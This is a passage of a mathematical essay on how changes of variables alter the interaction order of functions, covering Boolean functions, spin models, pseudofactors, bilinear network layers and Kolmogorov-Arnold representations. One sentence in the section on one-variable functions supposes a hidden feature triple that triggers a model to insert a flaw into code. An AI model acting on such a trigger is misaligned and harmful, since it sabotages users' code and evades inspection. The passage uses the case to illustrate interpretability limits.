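| AND of $n$ bits | $2^n$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| Inner product of $n$ bits | $2^n$ | 2 | $n$ |

The inner product has the same order-$k$ shares as AND, but it is much harder to approximate. With 20 fair bits, AND is on for about one input in a million, so always guessing "off" is nearly always right. For the inner product, each coefficient has magnitude about 0.001, so the best single parity, or its negation, is right on only 50.05 per cent of inputs. Terms of order 5 or less explain about 2 per cent of the variance, and no replacement of the bits by XORs raises that figure.

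But XORs still give a short way to compute the inner product if later steps can depend on earlier results. Looking up $b_1, b_3, \dots, b_{19}$ takes ten steps. The function is then the XOR of the even-numbered bits whose partners are on, so one more parity gives the answer. Complexity theorists call such a procedure a parity decision tree, and its depth is the largest number of parities it may need. The smallest possible depth is the same after any XOR change, because a parity of the old bits is also a parity of the new ones. The majority of three bits has depth 2. The first step checks whether bits 1 and 3 agree, and the second looks up bit 1 if they do and bit 2 if they don't.

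Zhang (2026) proved in *Parity Decision Trees of Depth O(4^d log ‖f̂‖_1) for Boolean Functions* that a function with F2-degree $d \ge 2$ and $k$ nonzero coefficients has depth at most a constant times $4^d \log k$. For $d = 2$, the exact bound is $1 + \tfrac12\log_2 k$, which gives 11 for the inner product of 20 bits, the same depth as the procedure above. A low F2-degree can therefore be useful even when the order stays high, but it describes the function as a sequence of steps rather than a short sum of low-order terms.

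### Few functions become much simpler

For at least half of all Boolean functions of $n$ bits, no XOR change lowers the order below $n$. Each function corresponds to one choice of which products of bits to include, counting the empty product, so a function drawn uniformly at random includes the product of all $n$ bits with probability one half. A function that includes this product has F2-degree $n$, and its order is $n$ under every XOR change.

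The order can fall below $n-1$ only if the polynomial omits the product of all $n$ bits and all $n$ products of $n-1$ bits. A random function meets this condition with probability $2^{-(n+1)}$. For 20 bits, an XOR change can therefore bring at most one function in two million below order 19.

Going below $n-3$ is far less likely still. The polynomial must also omit every product of $n-2$ or $n-3$ bits, so the share of functions that qualify is at most

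$$2^{-\left(1 + n + \binom n2 + \binom n3\right)} .$$

For 20 bits the exponent is $-1351$, which leaves fewer than one function in $10^{406}$. This bound holds despite the enormous number of XOR changes, because none of them alters the F2-degree.

Replacing bits by their XORs cannot give every function a low interaction order. If some choice of XORs brought a yes-or-no function of thousands of variables to order 3, the function would have F2-degree at most 3, and almost no functions do. But networks do not compute functions drawn at random, so we cannot infer from this how often XORs would simplify the function a trained network computes.

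### Interactions in statistical models

Beretta and colleagues studied the same changes of variables in probability distributions over bits. Their starting point is the spin model, in which each bit is a spin with value $+1$ or $-1$ and the probability of a setting $s$ is

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{\mu \in M} g_\mu\,\phi_\mu(s)\Big).$$

Each $\phi_\mu$, called an operator in the paper, is the parity of some subset of spins. A model is a set $M$ of operators to include, and the $g_\mu$ are parameters to fit to the data. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Apart from a constant, the exponent is the Fourier expansion of $\log p$, so the model's interaction order is the order of the log-probability. An XOR change of variables, called a gauge transformation in the paper, moves each parameter to another operator.

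Researchers usually restrict themselves to pairwise models, which contain only single spins and products of two. This keeps the number of parameters manageable, and one can draw the result as a network. Beretta and colleagues asked whether pairwise models are also simple in the sense of information theory. For $N$ data points and a model with $|M|$ operators, the cost of specifying the best-fitting parameters in advance is approximately

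$$\frac{|M|}{2}\log\frac{N}{2\pi} + c_M .$$

The first part depends only on the number of parameters. The second, the stochastic complexity $c_M$, measures how wide a range of datasets the model can fit. Between two models with the same number of parameters, the one with the lower $c_M$ is simpler.

Suppose Alice and Bob have the same data, but Bob's spins are XORs of Alice's. For each of Alice's models, Bob has one with the same number of operators that fits every dataset exactly as well. The two models must therefore have the same complexity, even if one contains only pairwise interactions and the other contains interactions among many spins.

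The formula for $Z$ shows what the complexity does depend on. Because an operator is always $+1$ or $-1$, $e^{g\phi} = \cosh g\,(1 + \phi\tanh g)$. Multiply these factors for all operators and add up the result over all settings of the spins. Every product of operators sums to zero unless it equals 1 for every setting, which is the definition of a loop. What remains is

$$Z = 2^n \prod_{\mu \in M}\cosh g_\mu \;\sum_{\text{loops } \ell}\;\prod_{\mu \in \ell}\tanh g_\mu ,$$

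where the sum includes the empty loop. Subset sizes do not appear anywhere in this formula. Beretta and colleagues classified models by the number of operators, the number of independent operators (the largest number that contain no loop) and the arrangement of the loops. If $m$ of the operators are independent, there are $2^{|M|-m}$ loops.

One of these classes contains 15 models of four spins, each with seven operators, three of them independent, and 16 loops. One member has every possible interaction among three spins and leaves the fourth alone. Another has all six pairs of the four spins and the product of all four, with no single-spin terms. The highest order is 3 in the first and 4 in the second, but both have a complexity of about 2.8, using natural logarithms. A model with seven independent operators needs at least seven spins and has a complexity of $7\log\pi$, or about 8.0, even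 though its highest order can be 1.

Loops lower the complexity because they limit which averages can occur together. If two spins are both nearly always $+1$, the average of their product must also be close to 1. In a small example from the preprint, the models $\{s_1, s_2\}$ and $\{s_1, s_2, s_1s_2\}$ have the same stochastic complexity, $2\log\pi$, so the extra interaction increases only the first part of the penalty.

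Pairwise models were relatively complex in this comparison. Replacing the triple in the three-spin model with all seven interactions by a single-spin term for the fourth spin gives a pairwise model with the same number of parameters but much higher complexity. The pairwise model with all four single spins and all six pairs is also more complex than the model in which a triple replaces one of the pairs. Beretta and colleagues concluded that the simplest models concentrate their interactions on a few spins and leave the rest independent, which makes them easy to falsify. A fully connected pairwise model is more flexible and can fit many kinds of data reasonably well.

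The proof that XOR changes preserve complexity is general, but the ranking of models is less secure because it rests on a calculation for every model of four spins and on formulas for special cases. The differences in $c_M$ also matter little once there are many more data points than parameters. And $c_M$ is necessarily independent of the choice of variables, since it depends only on the set of distributions that a model can produce. A scientist who has other reasons to use the original spins, such as each one representing a neuron, can still prefer pairwise interactions. Beretta and colleagues proposed testing a pairwise model against its XOR-changed versions by comparing how well they fit the data.

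### Models that do not depend on the starting variables

The result of a search restricted to pairwise models depends on the variables used to record the data. De Clercq, Moody and de Mulatier (2026), in *Modeling Discrete Data with High-Order Vector Potts Models*, illustrate this with two analysts, Bob and Alice, who describe the same three-spin data in different variables. Bob finds that a pairwise model fits best. In Alice's variables, that model contains a product of three spins, which her pairwise search does not allow, so she selects a different model. De Clercq and colleagues call a search equivariant if changing the variables before the search gives the same answer as changing them afterwards. A search over pairwise models can't be equivariant, because an XOR change can turn a pairwise model into one that is not pairwise. They also extended the theory to variables with more than two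 values, where the corresponding changes of variables again mix interactions of different orders.

de Mulatier, Mazza and Marsili (2020), in *Statistical Inference of Minimally Complex Models*, had already proposed a family of models that avoids this problem for bits. To build such a model, choose up to $n$ independent parities and divide them into groups. Within a group of $r$ parities, include all $2^r - 1$ of their products, and include no interactions between groups. An XOR change turns each group into another group of the same size, so the family as a whole stays the same. The name "minimally complex" reflects a conjecture that these models have the lowest complexity among all models with the same number of operators and the same number of independent operators. De Mulatier and colleagues checked this for up to four spins.

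These models are also easy to score. Bayesian model selection compares the probability of the data under each model, averaged over all values of the parameters. For most spin models this average is very hard to compute, but here a formula gives it directly from the number of times each setting of each group occurs in the data. The search has two steps:

1. Among all $2^n - 1$ parities, find the $n$ independent ones that are most biased, meaning that they take one value much more often than the other. These become the new variables.
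2. Find the best way to divide them into groups.

The first step considers every parity of the original bits, so the original choice of bits doesn't matter. It takes roughly $n2^n$ operations, which is feasible for nine variables but not for a thousand. The published version, *Bayesian inference of minimally complex models with interactions of arbitrary order* (2025), reports that fast scoring and invariance under XOR changes together make it possible to find the best model in the whole family for up to 15 variables, even though the family then contains $10^{68}$ models. For larger systems, the paper uses heuristics.

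De Mulatier and colleagues applied the two-step method to the votes of nine US Supreme Court justices. The first step selected Clarence Thomas's vote and eight products of two votes. A product of two votes records whether two justices agreed, so most of the new variables described agreement rather than individual votes. The most biased variable was the product of Thomas's and William Rehnquist's votes, whose average of 0.86 means that they voted the same way in 93 per cent of cases. The second step divided the nine new variables into three groups.

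### Factors with four levels

Factorial experiments offer an older example of the problem with playing-card suits, where the order depended on how one split a four-valued variable into bits. Suppose an agronomist compares four varieties of wheat. Variety is a single factor with four levels, but many standard designs require factors with two levels. The agronomist can label the varieties with two bits, $p$ and $q$, which statisticians call pseudofactors. The average yield of a variety is then

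$$\text{yield} = m + \alpha p + \beta q + \gamma pq .$$

The term $\gamma pq$ is part of the main effect of variety, even though it has the form of an interaction. Suppose the varieties labelled $(+,+)$ and $(-,-)$ yield 5 tonnes per hectare and the other two yield 3. Then $m = 4$, $\gamma = 1$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero, so the pseudofactors appear to matter only in combination. If the agronomist had instead given the two better varieties the same value of $p$, the yields would have been the same, but the whole difference would have been a main effect of $p$.

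The distinction matters in practice when an experiment is too small to include every combination. Let $w$ be $+1$ with fertiliser and $-1$ without. If $p$, $q$ and $w$ are all genuine two-level factors, experimenters often run only the four combinations for which $pqw = 1$. In those runs $w = pq$, so they can't separate the effect of $w$ from the interaction of $p$ and $q$, which they accept in the hope that the interaction is small. If $p$ and $q$ are pseudofactors, the same plan gives fertiliser to two varieties and withholds it from the other two, so any benefit of the fertiliser is indistinguishable from an ordinary difference between varieties. Because $pq$ is now a difference between varieties, $pqw$ is a three-way interaction of bits but only a two-way interaction of variety and fertiliser.

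XOR changes of $p$ and $q$ permute the three parities $p$, $q$ and $pq$ in all six possible ways. Combined with flips, they give all 24 ways of relabelling the four varieties, so they never change the order if variety is treated as one variable instead of two bits. Similarly, a group of $r$ parities in a minimally complex model acts as one variable with $2^r$ values, and it doesn't matter which $r$ parities describe it. Because the groups are independent, the log-probability is a sum of one function per group, so it has order 1 in these larger variables, even if its order in the original bits is high. The agronomist knows which bits belong together because they were chosen to encode the four varieties, but the groups in a minimally complex model must be inferred from data.

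## Mixing real-valued feature directions

Activations are real numbers, so an analyst who changes variables inside a network usually replaces the old variables with weighted sums of them, not with XORs. A term's degree can then differ from its interaction order, which is the number of distinct variables in it. For example, $z_1^2z_2$ has degree 3 but order 2. For bits, degree and order are equal.

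### Degree and the number of interacting variables

Let $z = Aw$, where $A$ is an invertible real matrix. Each old variable in $z$ is a weighted sum of the new variables in $w$. A polynomial has the same degree in either set of variables, for the same reason that XOR changes of variables preserve F2-degree.

The order can change, as ordinary multiplication shows:

$$z_1z_2 = \tfrac14\left[(z_1+z_2)^2 - (z_1-z_2)^2\right].$$

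If $w_1 = z_1+z_2$ and $w_2 = z_1-z_2$, the product $z_1z_2$ becomes $\tfrac14(w_1^2 - w_2^2)$, which has degree 2 but order 1 because each term contains only one variable. The same change of variables creates an interaction in $z_1^2$, which becomes $\tfrac14(w_1+w_2)^2$ and so contains the term $\tfrac12w_1w_2$.

A rotation can also move the order-$k$ shares gradually. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and have standard normal distributions. Then so do the variables $u$ and $v$ along two perpendicular directions turned by any angle $\theta$, and

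$$z_1z_2 = \tfrac12\sin 2\theta\,(u^2 - v^2) + \cos 2\theta\; uv .$$

The order-1 share is $\sin^2 2\theta$, which is 0 in the original directions, one half at 22.5 degrees and 1 at 45 degrees. If an analyst misses the best directions by five degrees, the order-2 share is only 3 per cent, but the strict order is still 2. For most other distributions, the new variables are not independent, so the shares are not defined. The same is true of XORs of biased bits.

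Any invertible linear change of variables preserves the number of essential variables, as it does the degree. *Direct Sum and Direct Product Decompositions of Multivariate Functions* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines this number using the function's partial derivatives, and it equals the smallest number of directions on which the function depends. The paper's example, $\sin(z_1+z_2) + \cos(2z_1+2z_2)$, has one essential variable because it depends only on $z_1+z_2$. The Fourier rank is a similar measure for functions of bits.

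### Quadratic forms lose all their cross terms

A quadratic form is a polynomial in which every term has degree 2. We can write it as $q(z) = z^TMz$, where $M$ is a symmetric matrix whose entry $m_{ij}$, for $i \ne j$, is half the coefficient of $z_iz_j$. By the spectral theorem, $M$ has $n$ perpendicular eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of length 1 with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, so

$$q(z) = \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot z)^2 .$$

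No cross terms remain. Linear terms and constants have order at most 1 whichever directions we choose, so every polynomial of degree 2 has order 1 in suitable directions.

The function $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_1x_3$ was an example that no XOR change can make additive. With real variables it has eigenvalues $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, and

$$z_1z_2 + z_2z_3 + z_1z_3 = \tfrac13(z_1+z_2+z_3)^2 - \tfrac14(z_1-z_2)^2 - \tfrac1{12}(z_1+z_2-2z_3)^2 .$$

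These directions are not the only ones that work. For any nonzero number $a$,

$$z_1z_2 = \tfrac14\left[(az_1 + z_2/a)^2 - (az_1 - z_2/a)^2\right],$$

so even a single product has infinitely many additive descriptions. Only $a = \pm1$ gives perpendicular directions, and whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the units in which one measures the variables. The number of positive and negative squares is the same in every additive description, a result known as Sylvester's law of inertia. For $z_1z_2$ there is always one of each.

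A basis that suits one output may not suit another. Take the two outputs $z_1z_2$ and $z_1^2 - z_2^2$, and write $z = pw_1 + qw_2$ for some new directions $p$ and $q$. The coefficients of $w_1w_2$ in the two outputs are

$$p_1q_2 + p_2q_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2(p_1q_1 - p_2q_2).$$

If both were zero, the product of the complex numbers $p_1 + ip_2$ and $q_1 + iq_2$ would be zero, so $p$ or $q$ would be zero and they would not form a basis. Each output has order 1 in the basis of its own eigenvectors, but no basis gives order 1 to both. A network layer has hundreds or thousands of outputs, so usually no single basis gives order 1 to all of them.

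### Cubic forms usually keep their interactions

A smooth function has order at most 1 exactly when all its mixed second derivatives are zero, that is, when its matrix of second derivatives, $H$, is diagonal. A linear change of variables with matrix $A$ replaces $H$ by $A^THA$. For a quadratic form, $H$ is the same everywhere, so one $A$ can diagonalise it. For a cubic form, $H$ varies from point to point, and a single $A$ would have to diagonalise all of these matrices. In *Derandomization and absolute reconstruction for sums of powers of linear forms*, Koiran and Skomra (2019) turn this condition into an exact test for whether a cubic form in $n$ variables is a sum of $n$ cubes in some basis.

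For example, $z_1^3 - 3z_1z_2^2$ has no additive basis. Its mixed derivative along $p$ and $q$ is

$$6z_1(p_1q_1 - p_2q_2) - 6z_2(p_1q_2 + p_2q_1),$$

and for this to be zero everywhere, both brackets must be zero, which we have just seen is impossible. If we change one sign, the interaction disappears at 45 degrees:

$$z_1^3 + 3z_1z_2^2 = \tfrac12\left[(z_1+z_2)^3 + (z_1-z_2)^3\right].$$

Almost every cubic form in three or more variables has order at least 2 in every basis, because it has more coefficients than a sum of cubes can match. A cubic form in $n$ variables has $\binom{n+2}{3}$ coefficients, while a sum of $n$ cubes has only $n^2$ adjustable numbers. Both counts are 4 for two variables, but they are 10 and 9 for three variables, and 171,700 and 10,000 for 100 variables.

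A similar count shows that with nine or more variables, almost every cubic form has order 3 in every basis. To lower the order to 2, a basis must remove all $\binom n3$ products of three different variables. A basis is specified by $n^2$ numbers, but rescaling the $n$ new variables doesn't change the order, so only $n^2 - n$ of these numbers can help. When $n \geq 9$, there are more products to remove than numbers to adjust.

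Huang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagonalizable Higher Degree Forms and Symmetric Tensors*, call higher-degree forms that are additive in some basis "very special and rare". They found that a typical form of degree 3 or more can't be split into two parts with no variables in common in any basis, although two-variable cubics are an exception. Among the quartics $z_1^4 + z_2^4 + tz_1^2z_2^2$, only those with $t = 0$ and $t = 6$ are additive in some real basis. Huang and colleagues also use an earlier result by Harrison that when such a basis exists for a form of degree 3 or more, its directions are unique apart from order and scale. So higher-degree terms can determine the directions when quadratic terms leave a choice.

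### More directions than dimensions

The form $z_1^3 - 3z_1z_2^2$ has no additive basis of two directions, but three directions in the same plane are enough. If $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ have length 1 and point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, then

$$z_1^3 - 3z_1z_2^2 = \tfrac43\left[(v_1\cdot z)^3 + (v_2\cdot z)^3 + (v_3\cdot z)^3\right].$$

For a product of three variables, four directions suffice:

$$24xyz = (x+y+z)^3 + (x-y-z)^3 + (-x+y-z)^3 + (-x-y+z)^3 .$$

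Expanding the cubes verifies this. Each variable has a plus sign in two brackets and a minus sign in the other two. The coefficient of $x^3$ in each cube is the sign of $x$, so the $x^3$ terms cancel. The coefficient of $x^2y$ is three times the sign of $y$, so those terms cancel too, as do the other terms with a repeated variable. The coefficient of $xyz$ is six times the product of the three signs. That product is $+1$ in every bracket, so the total is $4 \times 6 = 24$.

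The same cancellation works for any number of variables:

$$x_1x_2\cdots x_n = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}\,n!}\sum_{\varepsilon_2,\dots,\varepsilon_n = \pm1}\varepsilon_2\cdots\varepsilon_n\,(x_1 + \varepsilon_2x_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_nx_n)^n .$$

Averaging over the signs isolates one product, much as averaging over inputs isolates one Fourier coefficient. Setting some variables equal gives terms such as $x^2y$, so every polynomial can be written as a sum of powers of projections onto single directions.

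Removing all interactions from a product can take many directions. Carlini, Catalisano and Geramita proved in *The Solution to Waring's Problem for Monomials* (2011) that a product of $n$ variables requires exactly $2^{n-1}$ directions, even if the directions may have complex entries. That is 512 for ten variables and 524,288 for twenty. Since $xyz$ requires four directions, it can't have order 1 in any basis of three. The lowest possible order is 2, which we get by replacing $x$ and $y$ with their sum and difference.

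| Function | Order in the given variables | Lowest order in any basis | Directions needed for order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1z_2$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $z_1z_2+z_2z_3+z_1z_3$ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| $z_1^3-3z_1z_2^2$ | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| $z_1z_2z_3$ | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Carlini and colleagues cite a formula, proved by Alexander and Hirschowitz, for the number of directions a typical form needs. Apart from quadratic forms and a few other exceptions, it is the number of coefficients divided by the number of variables, rounded up. A typical cubic form in 1,000 variables therefore needs 167,167 directions, or possibly more if they must be real. A dictionary of a million features has room for all of them, so if somebody chose the dictionary to suit the function, such a cubic could be written with no interactions between features.

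### One hidden layer is additive in its neurons' inputs

A network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x) = c + \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(t_j + \beta_j), \qquad t_j = w_j\cdot x .$$

Each neuron takes a weighted sum $t_j$ of the inputs, adds a bias $\beta_j$ and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$. The output is a sum of functions of one $t_j$ each, so it has order 1 in these directions whatever the network computes. Mathematicians call a function of a single weighted sum a ridge function. *Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* (2020) examines when a function is a sum of ridge functions with directions fixed in advance, whereas training chooses a network's directions. With enough neurons and any of the usual nonlinearities, the network can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. Order 1 in the $t_j$ therefore places almost no restriction on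 the function.

The number of neurons limits what the network can compute. If $\sigma(t) = t^\ell$ and there are no biases, each neuron computes the $\ell$-th power of one linear combination of the inputs. *Information-Theoretic Guarantees for Recovering Low-Rank Tensors from Symmetric Rank-One Measurements* (2025) states that such a network with $r$ hidden neurons corresponds to a symmetric tensor of rank at most $r$. By Carlini and colleagues' result, multiplying eight inputs together would take 128 neurons that compute eighth powers. A deeper network could do it with 14 neurons that compute squares, using two for each multiplication, with eight in the first layer, four in the second and two in the third. However, each layer would be additive only in its own inputs, and the output would no longer be a sum of functions of single directions in the original input space.

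Most current language models also use gated layers, in which each neuron multiplies one weighted sum by a nonlinear function of another. Such a neuron depends on two directions jointly, so the layer has order 2 in the directions its weights define.

### Bilinear layers and their eigenvectors

A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the nonlinear function, so each neuron computes a plain product $(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)$. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used the fact that every output of such a layer is a quadratic form. Their method has three steps:

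1. Choose a direction $u$ in the layer's output, such as the one that raises the score for the digit 5.
2. Add up the neurons' products, weighted by their effect on $u$, to get an interaction matrix $Q$. Only its symmetric part matters, because $x^TQx$ uses the same $x$ on both sides.
3. Find the eigenvectors of $Q$ and interpret them as features.

The layer's output along $u$ is then exactly $\sum_i\lambda_i(v_i\cdot x)^2$. This sum has order 1 for any weights, including random ones. Experiments must determine how many eigenvectors matter and whether people can understand them.

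Pearce and colleagues found that few eigenvectors mattered in image classifiers with one bilinear layer, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). For the digit 5, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero. The first two positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two to the bottom of the digit. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. The top eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Eigenvectors picked up stray pixels at the edges of the images unless noise was added during training, which made them easier to interpret.

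One experiment tested the analysis on a task with a known answer. The model had to output yes if an image $x$ resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its photographic negative, and no otherwise. The analysis found one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector $v$ matched the target picture. Because $(v\cdot x)^2$ is large when $v\cdot x$ is either strongly positive or strongly negative, a function of the single variable $v\cdot x$ covers both cases.

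For language, Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer model with about 33 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of its bilinear layers. One output feature was active on words such as "not" and "never" and made positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. It was close to an AND of input features. Features for negation and negative sentiment affected it strongly together but had almost no effect separately.

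The eigenvalues of this output feature show the same structure. If $n$ and $s$ measure negation and sentiment along perpendicular directions, the product $c\,ns$ has eigenvalues $c/2$ and $-c/2$, with eigenvectors along the sum and difference of the two directions. The measured spectrum had two outliers, 0.62 and $-0.66$. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel, but adding negation strengthens the positive contribution. Together, the two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. On inputs where the feature was active, the correlation was 0.76, or 58 per cent of the variance. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this circuit.

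Pearce and colleagues also tested many features at once, including in two larger models of 162 and 335 million parameters trained on web text. With one eigenvector, the average correlation on active inputs was around 0.65, and with two it was above 0.75 for most features. These correlations depend heavily on the autoencoder that supplies the output features. When they trained one autoencoder for 16 times as long, the average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The layer's weights did not change, so whether the layer looked simple depended on the choice of output directions.

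Depth is a further obstacle because two bilinear layers in a row compute polynomials of degree 4, which rarely have an additive basis. One can trace each eigenvector back through the previous layer, but *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, notes that the number of first-layer eigenvectors grows as the width to the power of the number of layers. With a width of 512 and six layers, as in the TinyStories model, there would be $1.8\times10^{16}$ eigenvectors.

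The method also requires a bilinear model. In Pearce and colleagues' tests, bilinear layers performed as well as the usual gated ones for the same training time but needed slightly more data. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that gated layers remain the default in deployed models and concludes that a bilinear layer requires training from scratch. As an alternative, Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinearity from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, while continuing to train it. The loss was about 0.05 higher than with ordinary continued training, and the gap was shrinking. However, the result is a different network, so its eigenvectors need not describe the original.

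Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, instead kept the language model and changed the autoencoder. Its features are quadratic forms of the activations, either the square of the component along one direction or a weighted sum of a few such squares. On the 0.8-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen 3.5, the weighted sums gave lower reconstruction error than single squares. Autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training rewarded sparsity agreed on 15 to 50 per cent of individual features, but the spaces spanned by the features agreed above 90 per cent when sparsity was similar. Some ambiguity about directions is unavoidable with squares. For example, a feature that detects points on a circle has two equal eigenvalues, so any two perpendicular directions in the circle's plane describe it equally well.

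### What the one-variable functions hide

An additive description is useful when the directions form a basis, because one can then change the reading along one direction while holding the others constant, and the output changes by an amount that does not depend on the others. With more directions than dimensions, not every reading can be varied independently by changing the input. For example, the three readings at 0, 120 and 240 degrees always add up to zero, so changing one changes at least one other. This dependence also makes the order ambiguous. If $t_1+t_2+t_3 = 0$, then $t_1t_2 = \tfrac12(t_3^2 - t_1^2 - t_2^2)$, so the same function has order 2 when written as the left side and order 1 when written as the right side.

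Even with a basis, the one-variable functions still contain the interactions between the old variables. In the negation circuit, the square of $n+s$ contains $2ns$, the joint effect of negation and sentiment. The list of eigenvectors shows only that the model responds to a sum and a difference. A reader has to multiply out the squares to see that it negates sentiment. The resulting description in terms of the two original features has order 2, but in this case it is easier to understand than the lower-order one.

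Less regular one-variable functions can represent interactions among all the bits. The parity of $n$ bits is a zigzag function of the direction $b_1 + \dots + b_n$. The direction $b_1 + 2b_2 + 4b_3 + \dots + 2^{n-1}b_n$ takes a different value for every setting of the bits, so every function of the bits has order 1 in it, with a lookup table as the one-variable function. A claim that a function has order 1 in some directions therefore needs a restriction on the one-variable functions, much as Minsky and Papert's definition needed one on partial predicates.

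A function of one variable can still depend on many combinations of features. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 features, each either 0 or 1, subtracts 2, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron is a single term in an additive list of neurons, and its nonlinearity has one bend. But it becomes active whenever at least three features are on, and there are 166,167,000 possible triples. If one of those triples triggers the model to insert a flaw into code, someone checking the neuron still has to find that triple, even though the list of neurons is short.

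## Adding derived variables

A change of variables replaces the list of variables, while a derived variable is computed from variables already on the list and added to them. Any function $f$ has order 1 once we add $y = f(x)$ to the list. Minsky and Papert ruled out this trivial way to get low order by limiting their partial predicates, and lists of derived variables need a limit too.

### Relabelling the inputs freely

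Arbitrary relabellings of the inputs can have nearly the same effect without adding variables. Rao and Shinkar (2015), in *On Lipschitz Bijections between Boolean Functions*, start from the fact that some relabelling of the $2^n$ input settings turns any yes-or-no function into any other that is on for equally many inputs. The relabelling pairs the "on" inputs of the first function with those of the second, in any order, and does the same with the "off" inputs. A single bit is on for exactly half of all inputs, so every balanced function, meaning one that is also on for exactly half, becomes a single bit under some relabelling.

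The majority of three bits is balanced, and no XOR change brings it below order 2. Let $y_1$ be the majority itself, and let two more bits, $y_2$ and $y_3$, encode the four possibilities for which bit, if any, disagrees with it. Together the new bits determine the old ones, and the majority now has order 1. But each old bit now has order 3, because it equals $y_1$ except when $y_2$ and $y_3$ together hold the code for that bit. Relabelling can bring all 70 balanced functions of three bits to order 1, while XOR changes can do so for only 14.

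Requiring that inputs differing in one bit stay close together does little to exclude contrived relabellings. Replacing $x_1$ by the parity of all $n$ bits meets this requirement, since flipping one old bit changes at most two new ones. Rao and Shinkar proved that for nearly every balanced function, some relabelling turns it into a single bit while changing at most two bits in all but a fraction of order $1/n$ of the inputs. *Lipschitz bijections between boolean functions* (2018) strengthened this by showing that, for nearly every balanced function, there is such a relabelling where both it and its inverse keep neighbouring inputs within a constant distance of each other.

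Majority is an exception. Suppose a relabelling makes the majority of $n$ bits a single new bit. If every old bit is on, flipping the new bit must leave at most half of the old bits on, so it changes at least $n/2$ of them.

Relabelling does have one firm limit. For a function with values 0 and 1, the Fourier coefficient on the full set of $n$ bits is

$$\frac{(\text{number of "on" inputs of even parity}) - (\text{number of "on" inputs of odd parity})}{2^n}.$$

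If the function is on for an odd number of inputs, this difference is odd, so it cannot be zero. Relabelling doesn't change the number of inputs for which the function is on, so the function has order $n$ under every relabelling, not just under XOR changes. This applies to half of all functions, including AND, which is on for a single input. AND still has order 1 if it is added to the list as an extra variable.

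### Continuous functions and smoothness

For continuous functions, a short list of derived variables is enough for every function at once. In 1900 David Hilbert conjectured that the solutions of a certain seventh-degree equation, which depend on three coefficients, could not be built from continuous functions of two variables. Kolmogorov and Arnold proved in the 1950s that they can. Feng and Gartside (2009), in *On Hilbert's 13th Problem*, state Kolmogorov's final version as follows. Every continuous function of $n$ variables between 0 and 1 has the form

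$$f(x) = \sum_{q=1}^{2n+1} g_q\big(\phi^q(x)\big), \qquad \phi^q(x) = \sum_{p=1}^{n}\psi^{pq}(x_p).$$

The inner functions $\psi^{pq}$ are the same for every $f$, and only the $g_q$ depend on $f$. Each $\phi^q$ is a derived variable of order 1 in the original variables, and every continuous function has order 1 in the $2n+1$ variables $\phi^q$. For a function of three variables, there are seven derived variables.

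The proof is a refined version of the lookup table that gave every function of bits order 1 in the direction $b_1 + 2b_2 + 4b_3 + \dots$:

1. Fill the cube with small boxes separated by thin gaps, in $2n+1$ staggered ways, so that every point lies inside a box in at least $n+1$ of these grids.
2. Choose each $\phi^q$ so that it sends different boxes of its grid to separate intervals. The value of $\phi^q$ then identifies the box.
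3. Let $g_q$ return the value of $f$ in that box, divided by $n+1$. At any point at least $n+1$ of these contributions are about right, and the other $n$ or fewer may be wrong.
4. The remaining error is at most $(2n+1)/(2n+2)$ of the largest value of $f$, or five sixths for two variables. Repeat with smaller boxes to reduce the error further, and add up the results.

The same $\phi^q$ have to separate the boxes at every scale, which makes them very irregular. The representation is also far from unique, according to the review *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026). *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) cites a proof by Sternfeld that the number of terms cannot in general be reduced below $2n+1$.

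Requiring smoothness again limits which functions can be built from functions of fewer variables. Vitushkin showed in 1954 that if $n/q > n'/q'$, then some functions of $n$ variables with $q$ continuous derivatives are not compositions of functions of $n'$ variables with $q'$ continuous derivatives. For $n = 3$, $n' = 2$ and $q = q' = 1$, this means that some continuously differentiable functions of three variables cannot be built from continuously differentiable functions of two. Addition is a smooth function of two variables, so smooth one-variable functions and addition cannot build them either. The limit depends on how smooth the pieces must be. For three-variable functions with three continuous derivatives, Vitushkin's condition rules out two-variable pieces that also have three, but not pieces with two.

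This limit holds only for exact representations. *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2 Smoothness* (2025) gives an approximate version whose one-variable functions have two continuous derivatives. *Two fixed functions can approximate any continuous function* (2026) shows that two functions, the same for every target, are enough if they can be added and composed any number of times. When approximation is allowed, functions still differ in how many pieces are needed to approximate them.

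### Counting the steps

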